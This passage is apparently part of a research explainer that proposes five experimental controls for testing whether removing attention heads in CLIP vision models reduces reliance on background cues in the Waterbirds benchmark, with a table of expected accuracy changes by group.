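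### Five controls

An experiment on Waterbirds could rule out most of these alternative explanations with five controls. The first is to remove random heads from the same layers, as Yasser and colleagues did for FACET, and to report the mean and spread over many draws, not just the best draw as in the original Waterbirds experiment. This control tests whether removing any late heads would have helped as much as removing the ones chosen by their labels. Hundreds of draws are practical for edits to direct contributions, because each draw only requires adding stored vectors again.

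Researchers should also choose the heads on one set of images and measure the result on another, or they may mistake a lucky choice for a real effect. This applies to every choice based on accuracy, including thresholds and the number of heads. In the searches by Lin and colleagues, the score on the selection images kept improving during the last 30% of the run, after performance on the test data had levelled off.

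Reporting the accuracy of all four groups helps to distinguish less reliance on the background from a shifted boundary or a general improvement. The table shows the expected changes, assuming that accuracy starts above 50% in the noise case, and the changes in percentage points when Gandelsman and colleagues removed ViT-L's location heads:

| Effect of the edit | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water |
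|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliance on the background | Up | Up | Down or unchanged | Down or unchanged |
| Boundary shifted to favour "landbird" | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Less unrelated noise | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| ViT-L, location heads removed | +25.2 | +11.6 | +0.1 | −1.0 |

The margins can show changes too small to alter an answer. *Debiasing CLIP* plotted them for matched and mismatched images, and found that RoboShot and Ortho-Cali improved the margins for mismatched images but worsened them for matched ones. The full Locate-Then-Correct method improved both sets of margins in ViT-L and ViT-H.

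The fourth control is a task that needs the cue, such as naming the background. If bird classification improves but CLIP names backgrounds as well as before, the improvement doesn't show that the edit removed the background from the image vector. The control also helps interpret a null result. If removing a suspected background head affects neither task, the edit may have removed too little information to test whether CLIP relies on the background.

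Finally, the edited model should also be tested on a task unrelated to birds or backgrounds, such as recognising digits. If accuracy rises, the heads may have been harmful in general, and the improvement on Waterbirds is weaker evidence that they carried background cues. If accuracy falls, the heads also carried something useful, so the edit is not harmless. When Lin and colleagues removed heads chosen using everyday photographs, the share of searches that ranked the right image first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images, but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% for pictures of computer code, calculations and Chinese text.
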